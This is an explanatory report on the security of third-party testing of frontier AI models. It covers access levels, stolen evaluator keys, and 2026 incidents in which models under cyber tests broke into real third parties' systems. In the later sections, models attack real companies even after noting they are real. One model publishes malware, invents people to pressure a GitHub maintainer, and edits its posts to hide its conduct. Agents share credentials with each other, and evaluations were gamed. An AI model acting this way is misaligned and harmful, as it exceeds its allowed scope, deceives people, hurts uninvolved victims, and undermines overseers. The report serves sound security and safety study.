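# Security and integrity of third-party evaluation of frontier AI models

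## What outside evaluators are given and what can go wrong

Third-party evaluation of a frontier AI model is testing by an organisation other than the company that built it. "Frontier" means at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. Most of the tests concern danger: whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives the people it works for, and whether its safeguards hold up when somebody tries to get round them. Developers run these tests themselves and also invite outsiders to run them. The reasons OpenAI gives for outside testing in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) include guarding against blind spots and building trust in the company's own testing.

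Evaluators need things that a developer would normally keep private, such as a login to an unreleased model. They also have material that the developer should not see, such as the test questions. Both can leak, and a score can be wrong even if nothing leaks.

### The parties

The developer builds the model and holds its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model. It normally runs the model on servers it controls.

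There are still few evaluators. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study from the British defence think tank RUSI, names several. METR measures how much substantial work a model can do on its own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Irregular focuses on cybersecurity. Governments also test models, through bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

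The test author writes the questions or tasks. This is often the evaluator, though evaluators also borrow tests from academics and others. An evaluation vendor sells tests, test environments or testing software. Brinsa (2026), in *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing*, points out that software which uses one model to grade another needs API keys. An API key is a secret string that lets whoever holds it send requests to a model under the owner's account. A software vendor may therefore have access to the models even if it has no part in designing or judging the test.

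The roles of outside evaluators overlap. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes outsiders who check a developer's results, test with their own methods, or fill gaps in the developer's internal team. An outsider who fills gaps is closer to a contractor than to an inspector, which affects how far a reader can treat the results as independent.

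### One evaluation, from contract to published score

Engagements vary, but evaluators describe their practice in enough detail to construct a typical case. Suppose an evaluator is testing an unreleased model for hacking ability.

An outside evaluation starts with a contract and a confidentiality agreement. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to show that they can handle privileged access before they get any, and then to receive only the minimum they need. At this point the evaluator knows only that a certain company has a new model and when testing begins, but even that is sensitive. In a February account of its confidentiality rules, METR (2026) describes giving each unreleased model an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff then refer to the "playful-panda lab", even when both people know which company they mean. METR also warns staff that saying it has *no* access to a particular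 model gives information away, because it narrows down which models METR might have.

Next the evaluator prepares. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes settling the experiments, the scoring rules and even a draft of the report before the model arrives, a practice scientists call preregistration. The evaluator and the test author now hold a private test set of questions and answers, which they keep unpublished so that models cannot have trained on them. If the material reaches the model anyway, the model's score will overstate its ability, a problem called contamination. AISI also builds risk models, which trace how a given ability could lead to real harm and often depend on highly sensitive information about threat actors. The test can go ahead without the developer having any of this material.

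The developer gives the evaluator an API key, which lets the evaluator send prompts to the model and receive its answers while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Every private test question therefore passes through the developer's machines. AISI names non-logging guarantees, which are promises that the developer will not record the test traffic, as one way to protect a test. Without such a promise, or if the developer breaks it, the developer ends up with a copy of the questions.

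According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations treated the model as a chatbot and asked it questions as a user would. Models now also work as agents, running commands and using software over many steps, which takes more infrastructure to test. The harness is the software that gives the model its tasks and tools and records what it does. AISI wrote one called Inspect and made it public. The sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep the model's actions from affecting other systems. A common test of hacking ability is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the evaluator hides a secret (the "flag") in a practice network and the model has to find it. These exercises are easy to score automatically because the model either produces the flag or does not.

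As the test runs, the harness stores a transcript of the model's messages, reasoning and tool use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, gives guidance on these records in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance tells evaluators to begin with small trial runs and to label each record as a debugging run or a final one. It also tells them to note the model version, the settings and the exact version of the test code, because the records may be impossible to interpret later without these details. The evaluator holds the transcripts, as does any vendor whose software stores them.

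The scorer is the program or model that decides whether the tested model passed each task. In a capture-the-flag exercise, it only has to check whether the submitted string matches the correct one. For open-ended answers, AISI has a second model grade against a rubric from subject experts, and calibrates that grader with scores from human experts. If the grading model runs on another company's servers, that company receives the questions, answers and rubric. Somebody should read the transcripts after scoring, because a model can score well without solving the task. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science mentions models that search for the answers online or find a solution file in the test environment.

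Finally, the evaluator reports to the developer, and some of the findings become public. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says assessments increasingly need to disclose the system under test, its tools and harness, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. Even with these disclosures, a reader sees only a score and a description of the evaluation, without access to the evaluator's private questions, the developer's model or, usually, most of the transcripts.

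### How deep the access goes

The evaluation above needed only prompts and answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access, meaning that the evaluator sees the model's outputs but not how it produced them.

Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each piece of text it produced. It can also include fine-tuning, which is further training on the evaluator's own data. White-box access lets the evaluator see and change the model's internal state. The evaluator gets the activations (the values the model computes on the way to an answer) and the gradients (how a result would shift if each weight changed slightly), and can set its own objective when fine-tuning.

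Evaluators want more than a model's outputs because a sample of outputs can miss rare answers. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous one-word answer once in a thousand tries. An evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can read the answer's probability directly. But log-probabilities can also help an outsider work out the model's size and architecture, which are trade secrets.

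Depth is one of three dimensions of access that Charnock and colleagues distinguish, along with information about the model and time to test it. They combine the three into access levels, AL1 to AL3, and match these to the standards in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. In the table, a helpful-only variant is a version of the model without the training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Safety classifiers are separate filters that check prompts and answers for dangerous content.

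| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Prompts and outputs, including raw reasoning; versions from different points in training; helpful-only variants; classifiers on or off | The developer's standing instructions to the model; dual-use topics in the training data; how the safety filters work and perform; brief statements about internal test results | At least 20 business days |
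| AL2 (grey-box) | AL1, plus fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, log-probabilities and classifier responses | AL1, plus tool configurations, run-time settings and detailed methods behind internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 (white-box) | AL2, plus activations, gradients, custom training objectives and full access to the classifiers | AL2, plus the contents of datasets, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds and rules for staff access | More than 20 business days |

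Even AL1 includes the helpful-only model with the classifiers off. The term "black-box" describes how much of the model's internals an evaluator can see, and is a poor guide to how much harm a thief could do with the same access.

People also use the labels inconsistently. Hurel and colleagues adopt the three levels from this taxonomy but place the raw reasoning and the developer's standing instructions at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues place both at AL1. Two parties could therefore agree on "AL1 access" and expect different things.

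Evaluators have had much less time than the table sets out. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outsiders often tested the final version of a model shortly before release. That has begun to change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to nonpublic information such as how the companies use those models themselves. This access should improve tests, but it also makes an evaluator's own systems a more attractive target for attackers, and for longer.

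### What an evaluator has to store

In an August account of its security, METR (2026) sorts its holdings into four categories, from least to most sensitive.

| Category | Data | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published | Public transcripts and results | None |
| 2. Generic model access | Unpublished results and transcripts that involve only public models | API keys to public models |
| 3. Sensitive model access | Results and outputs from private models, or outputs that include hidden reasoning | API keys to hidden reasoning, to unreleased models or to models without their production safeguards |
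| 4. Highly sensitive information | Details of architecture and training, release dates, internal incidents at developers | None listed |

METR keeps categories 3 and 4 behind information barriers and lets researchers work more freely with categories 1 and 2. Only the people working on an evaluation can see that model's outputs, and each evaluation gets its own secret copy of the agent and analysis code. This seems a reasonable use of limited effort, though category 2 is also worth something to thieves. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to public models from METR.

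Whether material belongs in category 2 or category 3 depends on more than which model it involves. An ordinary transcript from a public model belongs in category 2, but a transcript from the same model that includes its hidden reasoning belongs in category 3. The two can look much alike in a database, so it is easy to file one in the wrong place. METR also puts an otherwise public model with a no-data-retention setting in category 2, and a model with its safeguards disabled or with government restrictions on access in category 3. It acknowledges that the scheme is simplified and that the gradations are multiplying.

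The four categories do not include private test questions. This may matter little for METR, because it shares its tasks fairly widely among its staff and eventually publishes much of that work. An evaluator whose whole method depends on unseen questions would need to add them, probably near the top.

### Why thieves would want a model without its safeguards

Someone who steals a key to a public model mainly gets free use of something anyone can buy, whereas a stolen key to a helpful-only model gives access to something that is not for sale.

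The public version of a model is trained to refuse many harmful requests, and classifiers may stop what the training lets through. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack has to get past both defences and may fail. Neither defence remains in a helpful-only model with the classifiers off. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator using such access for a cyberattack, although they think such misuse would be an extreme case. If the model is also unreleased, whoever misuses it may gain abilities that defenders have not yet had to face.

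This kind of access is hard for evaluators to do without, because a model's refusal doesn't show whether it could have carried out the request. AISI therefore asks for a helpful-only version alongside the release version, safeguards it can turn on and off, and the ability to fine-tune the model. If a developer withheld all of these, it would learn how well its model refuses but little about what the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum says assessors should give sufficient security guarantees in return, particularly for models with fewer protections than the release version.

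Testing can also create new risks. AISI notes that evaluators' work might produce systems that pose higher risks than the ones they received, and that these need protection to match. An evaluator's notes are dangerous too, because a record of which methods got past a classifier could help someone attack the public model. A developer can cancel a stolen key once somebody notices the theft, but if a list of working bypasses is stolen, the developer has to repair the safeguards themselves.

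### What needs protecting, and from whom

An evaluation must protect the secrecy of the access and the tests, the truth of the results, and the safety of unrelated systems.

Breaches of secrecy have the most obvious suspects. Criminals may want free computing or an unrestricted model, while states and competitors may want the model itself. Hurel and colleagues present a matrix of access types and risks that treats the ability to alter a model's internals as the most dangerous access to grant. They name states and competitors as the main suspects in model theft, and add criminals and insiders for theft of the know-how behind a model. An insider at the evaluator, the developer or a vendor may not need to break in. Leaks can also be accidental. An evaluator who works for several developers can unintentionally carry knowledge from one to the next, and anyone can misconfigure a server. When the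 secret is the test itself, the developer is also a suspect, because it gains from a good score and the questions pass through its machines.

The developer is the first party to consider as a source of misleading results. It could supply a different model from the one it sells, or publish only the runs that went well. An insider could alter a record. In principle, a competitor or a hostile state might want to make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, and a criminal might do this for pay. The model under test may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests an evaluation, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cautions that a model may have detected a test even if it never mentions it. Results can also be wrong by accident, for instance when a faulty configuration makes the model perform below its real ability.

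The RUSI study's risk categories cover the theft, misuse, alteration and exposure of models. They do not include false results, and the study does not list the developer as a threat actor. Google supported the project, and the list is roughly what a developer worried about losing its secrets would draw up. Because the public relies on the scores, it needs a list that also includes false results and the developer as a possible threat actor.

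The danger to outside systems comes mainly from the model. In a test of hacking ability, an agent tries to break into computers, and if it can reach beyond the sandbox, it may attack computers that belong to people outside the test. Evaluators sometimes allow internet access on purpose because, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains, it mirrors the tools a real attacker would have. A sealed sandbox is safer for everyone outside it, but testing in one may understate what the model could do. A criminal, a state or a dishonest insider with access to a model without safeguards could also use it to attack outside systems.

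Protecting one of the three can make another less secure. For example, a guarantee not to log queries keeps the evaluator's questions from the developer, but it also leaves the developer with fewer records to examine if someone steals the evaluator's key and uses it.

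## How evaluators' credentials and model access are stolen

In 2026 attackers stole model keys from METR and from Comet, which sells testing software, and probably reached keys that customers had stored with another vendor, Braintrust. A small group of outsiders also gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had decided was too dangerous to release publicly. Most of these cases began with an ordinary weakness, such as a forgotten account or a faulty login page. METR has described its case in the most detail.

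### METR's stolen key

In March 2026 a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon and had deliberately made it reachable from the open internet, behind a Google login. The server held an API key for METR's general account, which covers only public models.

The application on the server was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI had written most of the code from plain-language instructions. A mistake in its login check made the check silently fail open (let everyone in) rather than fail closed (lock everyone out). For several days, anyone who found the address could use the application.

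METR suspects that the attacker was searching public lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents, because a hastily built agent site may have a model API key behind it. The attacker asked one of the agents for its API key and got it. The attacker also added a login credential to the server to be able to return later, then ran public models on METR's account for three weeks.

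The attackers used credits with a commercial value of about $600,000. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR did not lose that sum, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*.

METR gives three reasons for not noticing sooner. First, its evaluations normally use a lot of computing, and its staff had got used to odd error messages about usage limits, many of which had nothing to do with high usage. Second, its internal dashboard didn't show all staff the requests that had hit those limits. Third, METR wasn't paying for the usage. A paying customer will eventually hit a budget or get an alarming invoice, but these credits had no natural limit, and at the time METR couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key.

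In February, a month before the theft, METR described security controls that included automated alerts that escalate if nobody resolves them within 12 hours, periodic reviews of who can access what, and security tests and audits at least once a year. But controls like these mostly cover an organisation's own systems, and the researcher had put a METR key on a personal server. METR has since clarified its rules about putting its keys or data on outside machines, and researchers now go through a security review before putting an application on the public internet.

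Once METR realised that no evaluation explained the usage, it traced the activity to the server and revoked all of the researcher's access. It replaced every key on the machine, wiped the researcher's laptop and told the developer. Calif, METR's security consultant, confirmed the findings and searched independently for further damage. METR believes the thief got only the one key.

### What a spending alert would have caught

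Spread evenly over 21 days, $600,000 is roughly $29,000 a day, or about $1,200 an hour. METR gives only the total and the duration, so the real usage may have been much less even.

If only the thief had been using the key, a spending alert set at $1,000 a day would have gone off within the first hour, and one set at $10,000 a day after a little more than eight hours. One set at $30,000 a day would never have gone off. If somebody had responded to either of the first two alerts by revoking the key by the end of the first day, the thief would have got about 5% of what they eventually took.

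METR had trouble spotting the thief's spending because its own researchers were using the same account. For example, if their work cost $5,000 on a quiet day and $50,000 during a large evaluation (invented figures), METR would have to set its spending alert above $50,000 a day to avoid false alarms. On a quiet day, the thief and the researchers together would spend about $34,000, which would not trigger the alert.

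A small customer can detect misuse of a stolen key much more easily. *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (Tech Newsday, 2026) describes a development company in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month on AI. After someone used its Google key for roughly two days, the company got a bill for more than $82,000, an increase that almost any alert would have caught.

An evaluator can get some of the same advantage by giving each project its own key. If one researcher's agents normally cost a few hundred dollars a day, $29,000 on that researcher's key is obviously abnormal, however much the rest of the organisation spends. METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where it can, and also monitors them for unusual use.

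A spending cap cuts a thief off automatically, whereas an alert only helps if somebody reads it. A cap of $50,000 a month on an otherwise unused key would have stopped METR's thief in under two days. But a cap also cuts off an evaluation that costs more than expected. An evaluator with less than a week to test a model can't spare a day, so it has good reason to set the cap high.

Alerts and caps also track spending, which is a poor guide to harm. METR's thief was conspicuous because they wanted a lot of computing. Someone who steals access to a model without safeguards may want only a handful of answers, which might cost a few dollars, too little for any workable spending limit to catch.

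### The May campaign and the exposed query tool

In early May, somebody warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may also have wanted access to frontier models. METR had much more worth stealing than the March key, because its work that spring also gave it access to four developers' internal models.

The attackers used AI agents heavily to look for weaknesses. They tried stolen passwords on METR's login services, tried to obtain the tokens that let one application act for a user in another, scanned new services as METR put them online, and sent staff fraudulent messages. In response, METR turned off nearly all its public-facing services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the attack had gone.

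Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed some unpublished evaluation results. Its public website, where anyone can read selected transcripts, included a tool that accepted read-only database queries. The tool returned only public data by default, but a bug made the unpublished results accessible too.

METR meant that database to hold only material from non-sensitive models, which should have limited the damage, but some data from its sensitive category (private models or hidden reasoning) had ended up there by accident. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR took the tool offline and paid a reward.

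The attackers had tried this tool in passing. METR thinks it highly unlikely that they got anything, since they would have had to find the bug, work out how to use it, pick out the sensitive transcripts and download them, all without triggering an error message. This seems right, though it depends on how complete the logs were. METR has since expanded its logging of database queries.

METR had taken the tool down in its first response to the campaign, but put it back a few days later without noticing the bug. Luckily, the attackers didn't try it again.

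Nearly all of this comes from METR's own account. Several of the AI companies it works with saw the account before publication, and METR made minor wording changes after their feedback. That is a reason for some caution, but METR also disclosed several embarrassing details that outsiders would have struggled to discover.

### Keys held by testing vendors

An evaluator that protects its own systems can still have an API key stolen through software it buys. For example, Comet's product Opik lets a team use one model to grade another's answers, and it stores the team's API keys for the models to do this.

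Between 24 and 26 October 2026, an intruder used an Opik key from an inactive account to get into a few of Comet's internal test workspaces. The intruder then used a flaw in Opik's settings to obtain 29 model keys. Brinsa, drawing on the statement *Opik Security Incident: October 2026* by Comet's Nimrod Lahav, reports that all 29 were keys Comet itself used for OpenAI and Anthropic models. Comet says its access logs, including those for accounts the intruder created, show that the intruder touched no customer's keys, data or account.

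The inactive account had no administrator rights, but this offered little protection because exploiting the flaw required only permission to edit the settings for model providers. Comet has not said whether the inactive account had this permission or whether the intruder got it through one of the new accounts.

Comet has also not described exactly how the intruder extracted the keys, but its fix gives a strong hint. Opik now makes the user re-enter a model key whenever the provider's address changes. Opik hides a saved key but sends it to that address with each request, so anyone able to change the address without re-entering the key may have been able to direct the key to a server they controlled.

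A program called Flyto2 Core had a similar flaw. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-67425* (2026), an entry in a public database of security flaws, the program would send its owner's model key to whatever address a user supplied. It checked the address but allowed any public server. Such a check may protect a company's internal network, but it doesn't protect the key. Comet has added address restrictions too, which matter because the intruder also tried to use Opik to reach other Comet systems.

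An evaluator that holds secrets might prefer to run Opik on its own machines, and Comet says the October intrusion did not affect anyone who did. But Brinsa points out that the open-source version comes with its login turned off, so anyone who can reach it over the network is effectively an administrator. Brinsa adds that the two standard ways of installing it also leave the new address check relaxed. An evaluator that wants the extra safety has to isolate the software and change those settings.

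Braintrust also sells software for testing and monitoring AI applications, and its customers seem to have been harmed more than Comet's. *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Braintrust found suspicious activity in one of its Amazon cloud accounts on 4 May and warned customers to replace their keys. According to SecurityWeek, the breach affected at least one customer, and three more saw suspicious spikes in their use of AI models.

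A similar risk exists outside testing. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) reports that an October breach at the coding tool OpenCode may have exposed its users' keys for these companies' models. A company that stores keys for many customers is an efficient target because one break-in can expose them all.

### Outsiders with access to Claude Mythos Preview

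The key METR lost gave access only to models that anyone can buy. The best-supported case of outsiders gaining access to a model that was not on sale is from April 2026.

Anthropic had restricted Mythos to selected partners because it is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Bloomberg, which saw screenshots and a live demonstration, reported that a small group had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune (2026) describes them as users in a private chat on Discord, a messaging service. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), one of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group combined that person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company, to work out where the model was.

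Anthropic at first said only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and that it had no sign that its own systems were affected. A week later, CAL-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, put the number of people at three, citing public reporting, and added that Anthropic had revoked their access. Since Anthropic revoked the access, it is reasonable to treat it as real, and to accept that it ran through a vendor.

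The rest is less certain. The account of the contractor's credentials and the Mercor data comes from Bloomberg. One unnamed person claimed that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models, while Anthropic reported no other problems with access control. The same person said the group had not used Mythos for cybersecurity. That isn't very reassuring, because SiliconANGLE says the group reportedly avoided such tasks to escape detection.

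The type of contractor is also unclear. "Evaluates" could mean testing a model for dangerous abilities or, equally, paying people to rate its answers, so the case doesn't show that a safety evaluator leaked a model. But safety evaluators share the weakness it shows, because their testers also need a working login to an unreleased model.

### Which control stops which step

A thief has to find a way in, get hold of a credential, use it, and avoid notice for long enough to benefit.

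Narrow permissions limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential. This was the control that worked for METR in March. The researcher had no access to unreleased models or developers' confidential information, so the server held no key to either. At Comet, the account could not administer anything, but the permissions still let some account the intruder controlled change where Opik sent a key.

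Short-lived keys limit how long a stolen credential works. In May 2026 the company behind LiteLLM, an open-source tool popular with AI developers, accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the company removed the file but never revoked the key, which still worked in October. An attacker then used it to gain control of LiteLLM's code and send out a version that stole users' credentials. The attacker could not have used the key if it had expired after a month.

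Key expiry alone would have helped METR less, because the attacker could still log in to the server and could have collected each new key as it arrived. The attacker would have had to keep coming back, which would have given METR more chances to notice, but METR would still have needed to find the server and shut it down.

It is also worth setting people's accounts to expire. Brinsa suggests that buyers of testing software remove a test user and check whether that user's key still works. He also recommends giving the testing software its own model key, because a team that shares one key between testing and a live product will hesitate to revoke it.

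METR now runs its public applications in an environment isolated from its internal systems, so a mistake in one of them should not expose internal records. Had this been in place in May, the faulty query tool could have returned only public data. Isolation does not protect a sensitive transcript that staff mislabel and copy to the public side.

Usage monitoring catches a thief only after they have started using the credential. Organizations have often noticed problems late or learned of them from outsiders. METR took up to three weeks to notice the March theft, and outsiders alerted it to both the May campaign and the query bug. Comet learned of its intrusion from an AI provider. Braintrust, however, found the suspicious activity itself.

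Part of the problem is that the developer can see how much traffic a key produces and where it comes from but doesn't know what the evaluator is planning, while the evaluator may not be watching the traffic. They could agree in advance which key an evaluation will use, on which dates and from which network addresses, and the developer could reject any request that doesn't match. Under that rule, METR's key would not have worked from a personal server, and the researcher would have discovered this before a thief could try the key.

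### Insiders and infected software

These controls do much less against someone who is supposed to have access. An insider can renew a short-lived key whenever it expires. Narrow permissions still limit which models the insider can reach, but someone who tests an unreleased model without its safeguards needs permission to use that model. A few harmful requests would cost far less than a spending cap allows.

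Evaluators are harder to monitor than ordinary customers because their normal work looks like misuse. Someone who tests a model's hacking ability repeatedly asks it to attack computer systems. To tell a legitimate request from a private project, a reviewer would have to read the requests and compare them with the test plan. A second member of the evaluator's staff could do this, but if the developer does it, the developer sees the private test questions.

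Infected software on an evaluator's machine creates a similar problem, since it can act with the permissions of whoever is logged in. Users downloaded the malicious version of LiteLLM about 49,000 times, though it was available for only about two hours. Martin reports that within four and a half hours of its release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they gave access to. Keys that last a day give little protection against an attacker who works that fast, especially if the infected program is still running when the next key arrives.

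Protected hardware may eventually let evaluators study a model's internals without being able to copy its weights, but it would not stop an authorised tester from asking the model a dangerous question and writing down the answer.

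## Test environments connected to real systems by mistake or by design

In 2026, several models under test broke into computers belonging to people who had nothing to do with the testing. In environments supplied by Irregular, the cybersecurity evaluator, the models had an internet connection that nobody knew about. At AISI, staff had deliberately connected the models to the internet but had put few limits on what they could do there.

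### A network that should have been closed

Irregular evaluates AI models and also builds test environments that it sells to developers. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure led Anthropic to begin searching its own records for similar incidents two days later, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six runs, all of which were capture-the-flag exercises in Irregular's environments.

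OpenAI (2026) disclosed a related case on 4 August. Willison (2026), who keeps a running list of such accidents on his blog, quotes confirmations that Meta gave on 5 August and Google gave in September.

| Developer and model | Effect on outside systems | Public disclosure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (one run, January) | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | After 31 August |
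| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took credentials from one company and reached several hundred rows of live data | 30 July |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | 30 July |
| Anthropic, internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | 30 July |
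| OpenAI, unnamed model | Exploited a real website and used credentials it found | 4 August |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Exploited a security flaw at another company | 5 August |
| Google, Gemini (May) | Got into protected systems at three companies | 18 September |

Anthropic's prompts described each exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but Irregular's machines were connected to the internet because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic had written the prompts and Irregular had built the network, and neither had checked that the two matched. Trying to open an outside web page from the machines before each run would probably have exposed the mistake.

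Falsely telling the model that it had no internet access may have been worse than not mentioning access at all. A model that reads this and then loads a real company's website can plausibly conclude that somebody built the site for the exercise, because test designers do add realistic details. The prompts also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

In the Opus 4.7 case, Irregular had also given the fictional target a name that matched a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that its engineers normally check for such clashes but missed this one because the site was obscure. When Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, it found the real company and attacked that instead. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

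Anthropic's first search missed the January incident because the AI agent it relied on overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which is investigating the incidents independently. Anthropic says in a later assessment that it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. It is much better evidence than the first search, though it still depends on a Claude model to recognise misconduct by other Claude models.

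### Six months without an alarm

The earliest known break-in happened in January, and Anthropic found its first in late July. PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, automatically removed the malicious package about an hour after Mythos 5 uploaded it, but nobody traced the package to a test. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations affected by the July cases, and neither had noticed anything.

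Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified the three incidents, evidence of which was already in the transcripts. On 27 July it told Irregular and began notifying the victims, and on 29 July Irregular told OpenAI.

Irregular attributes the delay partly to the rarity of the incidents. It says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, are consistent with that.

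Reviewing a sample of transcripts is a poor way to find events this rare. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company generally ran automated reviews of evaluations after the fact, and on only a sample. If it had reviewed one run in twenty (an invented figure), it would have had about a 26% chance of including at least one of the six. A reviewer would still have had to notice an unauthorised attack in a transcript full of authorised ones.

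### One vendor, four developers

Irregular says all the public disclosures concern the same underlying issue, which arose from a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its three July incidents. Anthropic's account is more convincing, because Irregular's deals mainly with a fictional company name that matched a real website, which doesn't explain why a model published malicious software on PyPI.

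Several developers used the same scenario, so one vendor's failure to avoid the name clash led models from different companies to attack the same real website. The website's owner had no connection to any of the developers and, according to Irregular, lacked several common security protections.

Each developer could see only its own transcripts, so only Irregular could spot a pattern across its customers. Once Anthropic had raised the problem, Irregular could warn the others. This is an advantage of a shared vendor, but in this case it helped only after a customer had found the fault.

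Customers also had a lot of control over what the public learned. Irregular delayed its account until the customers involved had commented. Google had known about the three Gemini intrusions since July but disclosed them only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. According to the report Willison quotes, Google did not think they warranted disclosure because the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it determined it was in a real company's system.

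Google's reasoning makes some sense for a single harmless event, but other developers using the same vendor needed to know about the open network whether or not Gemini had done any damage. A contract could require a vendor to warn every customer of a shared environment as soon as it finds a fault, without naming the customer whose model exposed it. OpenAI has said it will set clearer rules for incident notification as part of a review of its outside testing.

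### Open internet access at AISI

Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran seven models in 122 runs to compare two cyber ranges, which are practice networks that imitate real ones. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that staff had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. Staff had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Both were common practice.

AISI found 19 actions beyond the limits of the test, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when somebody objected in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls this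 conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. But it warns that several cases came close to causing harm, and that alert people rather than a technical barrier prevented it.

Agents in separate runs could leave things for each other on the open internet, even though AISI had isolated them from its internal systems. One agent publicly posted instructions for other agents on how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used those accounts. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access credential that another developer's agent had left in public.

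On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the alert came late, as the behaviour had begun on 25 July. The timeline of the GitHub case in AISI's technical report, which Willison describes, covers 34.5 hours.

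AISI gives several causes. The agents pursued a difficult goal persistently, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to conclude that no permitted solution existed. AISI doesn't think the faulty prompt fully explains the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation live.

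According to OpenAI, the prompt also did not explain what the agents could use the internet for, although it listed the networks they could attack and several systems they had to leave alone. AISI had not thought it necessary to rule out social engineering for models with safety training.

AISI admits that it was too slow to revisit an old judgement about the risk of internet access. It had new reason to do so on 21 July, four days before the runs began, when it reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Willison was most surprised that the agents had no network restrictions. AISI already had fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations, but not in these tests, which needed them most.

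### Whether it mattered that the targets were real

If the models attacked real people only because they mistook them for part of the exercise, clearer information should prevent many of the attacks. AISI and Anthropic both tested this.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt AISI's test as a simulation and ran Mythos 5 through it again. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) reports in an October summary of the work that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack.

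The rebuilt test was a simulation, so Mythos 5's conclusion that the people in it were fake was correct, even if its reasons were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat such attacks as important evidence of misbehaviour. This seems sound, because Mythos 5 had given the same excuse on the real internet, where it was false.

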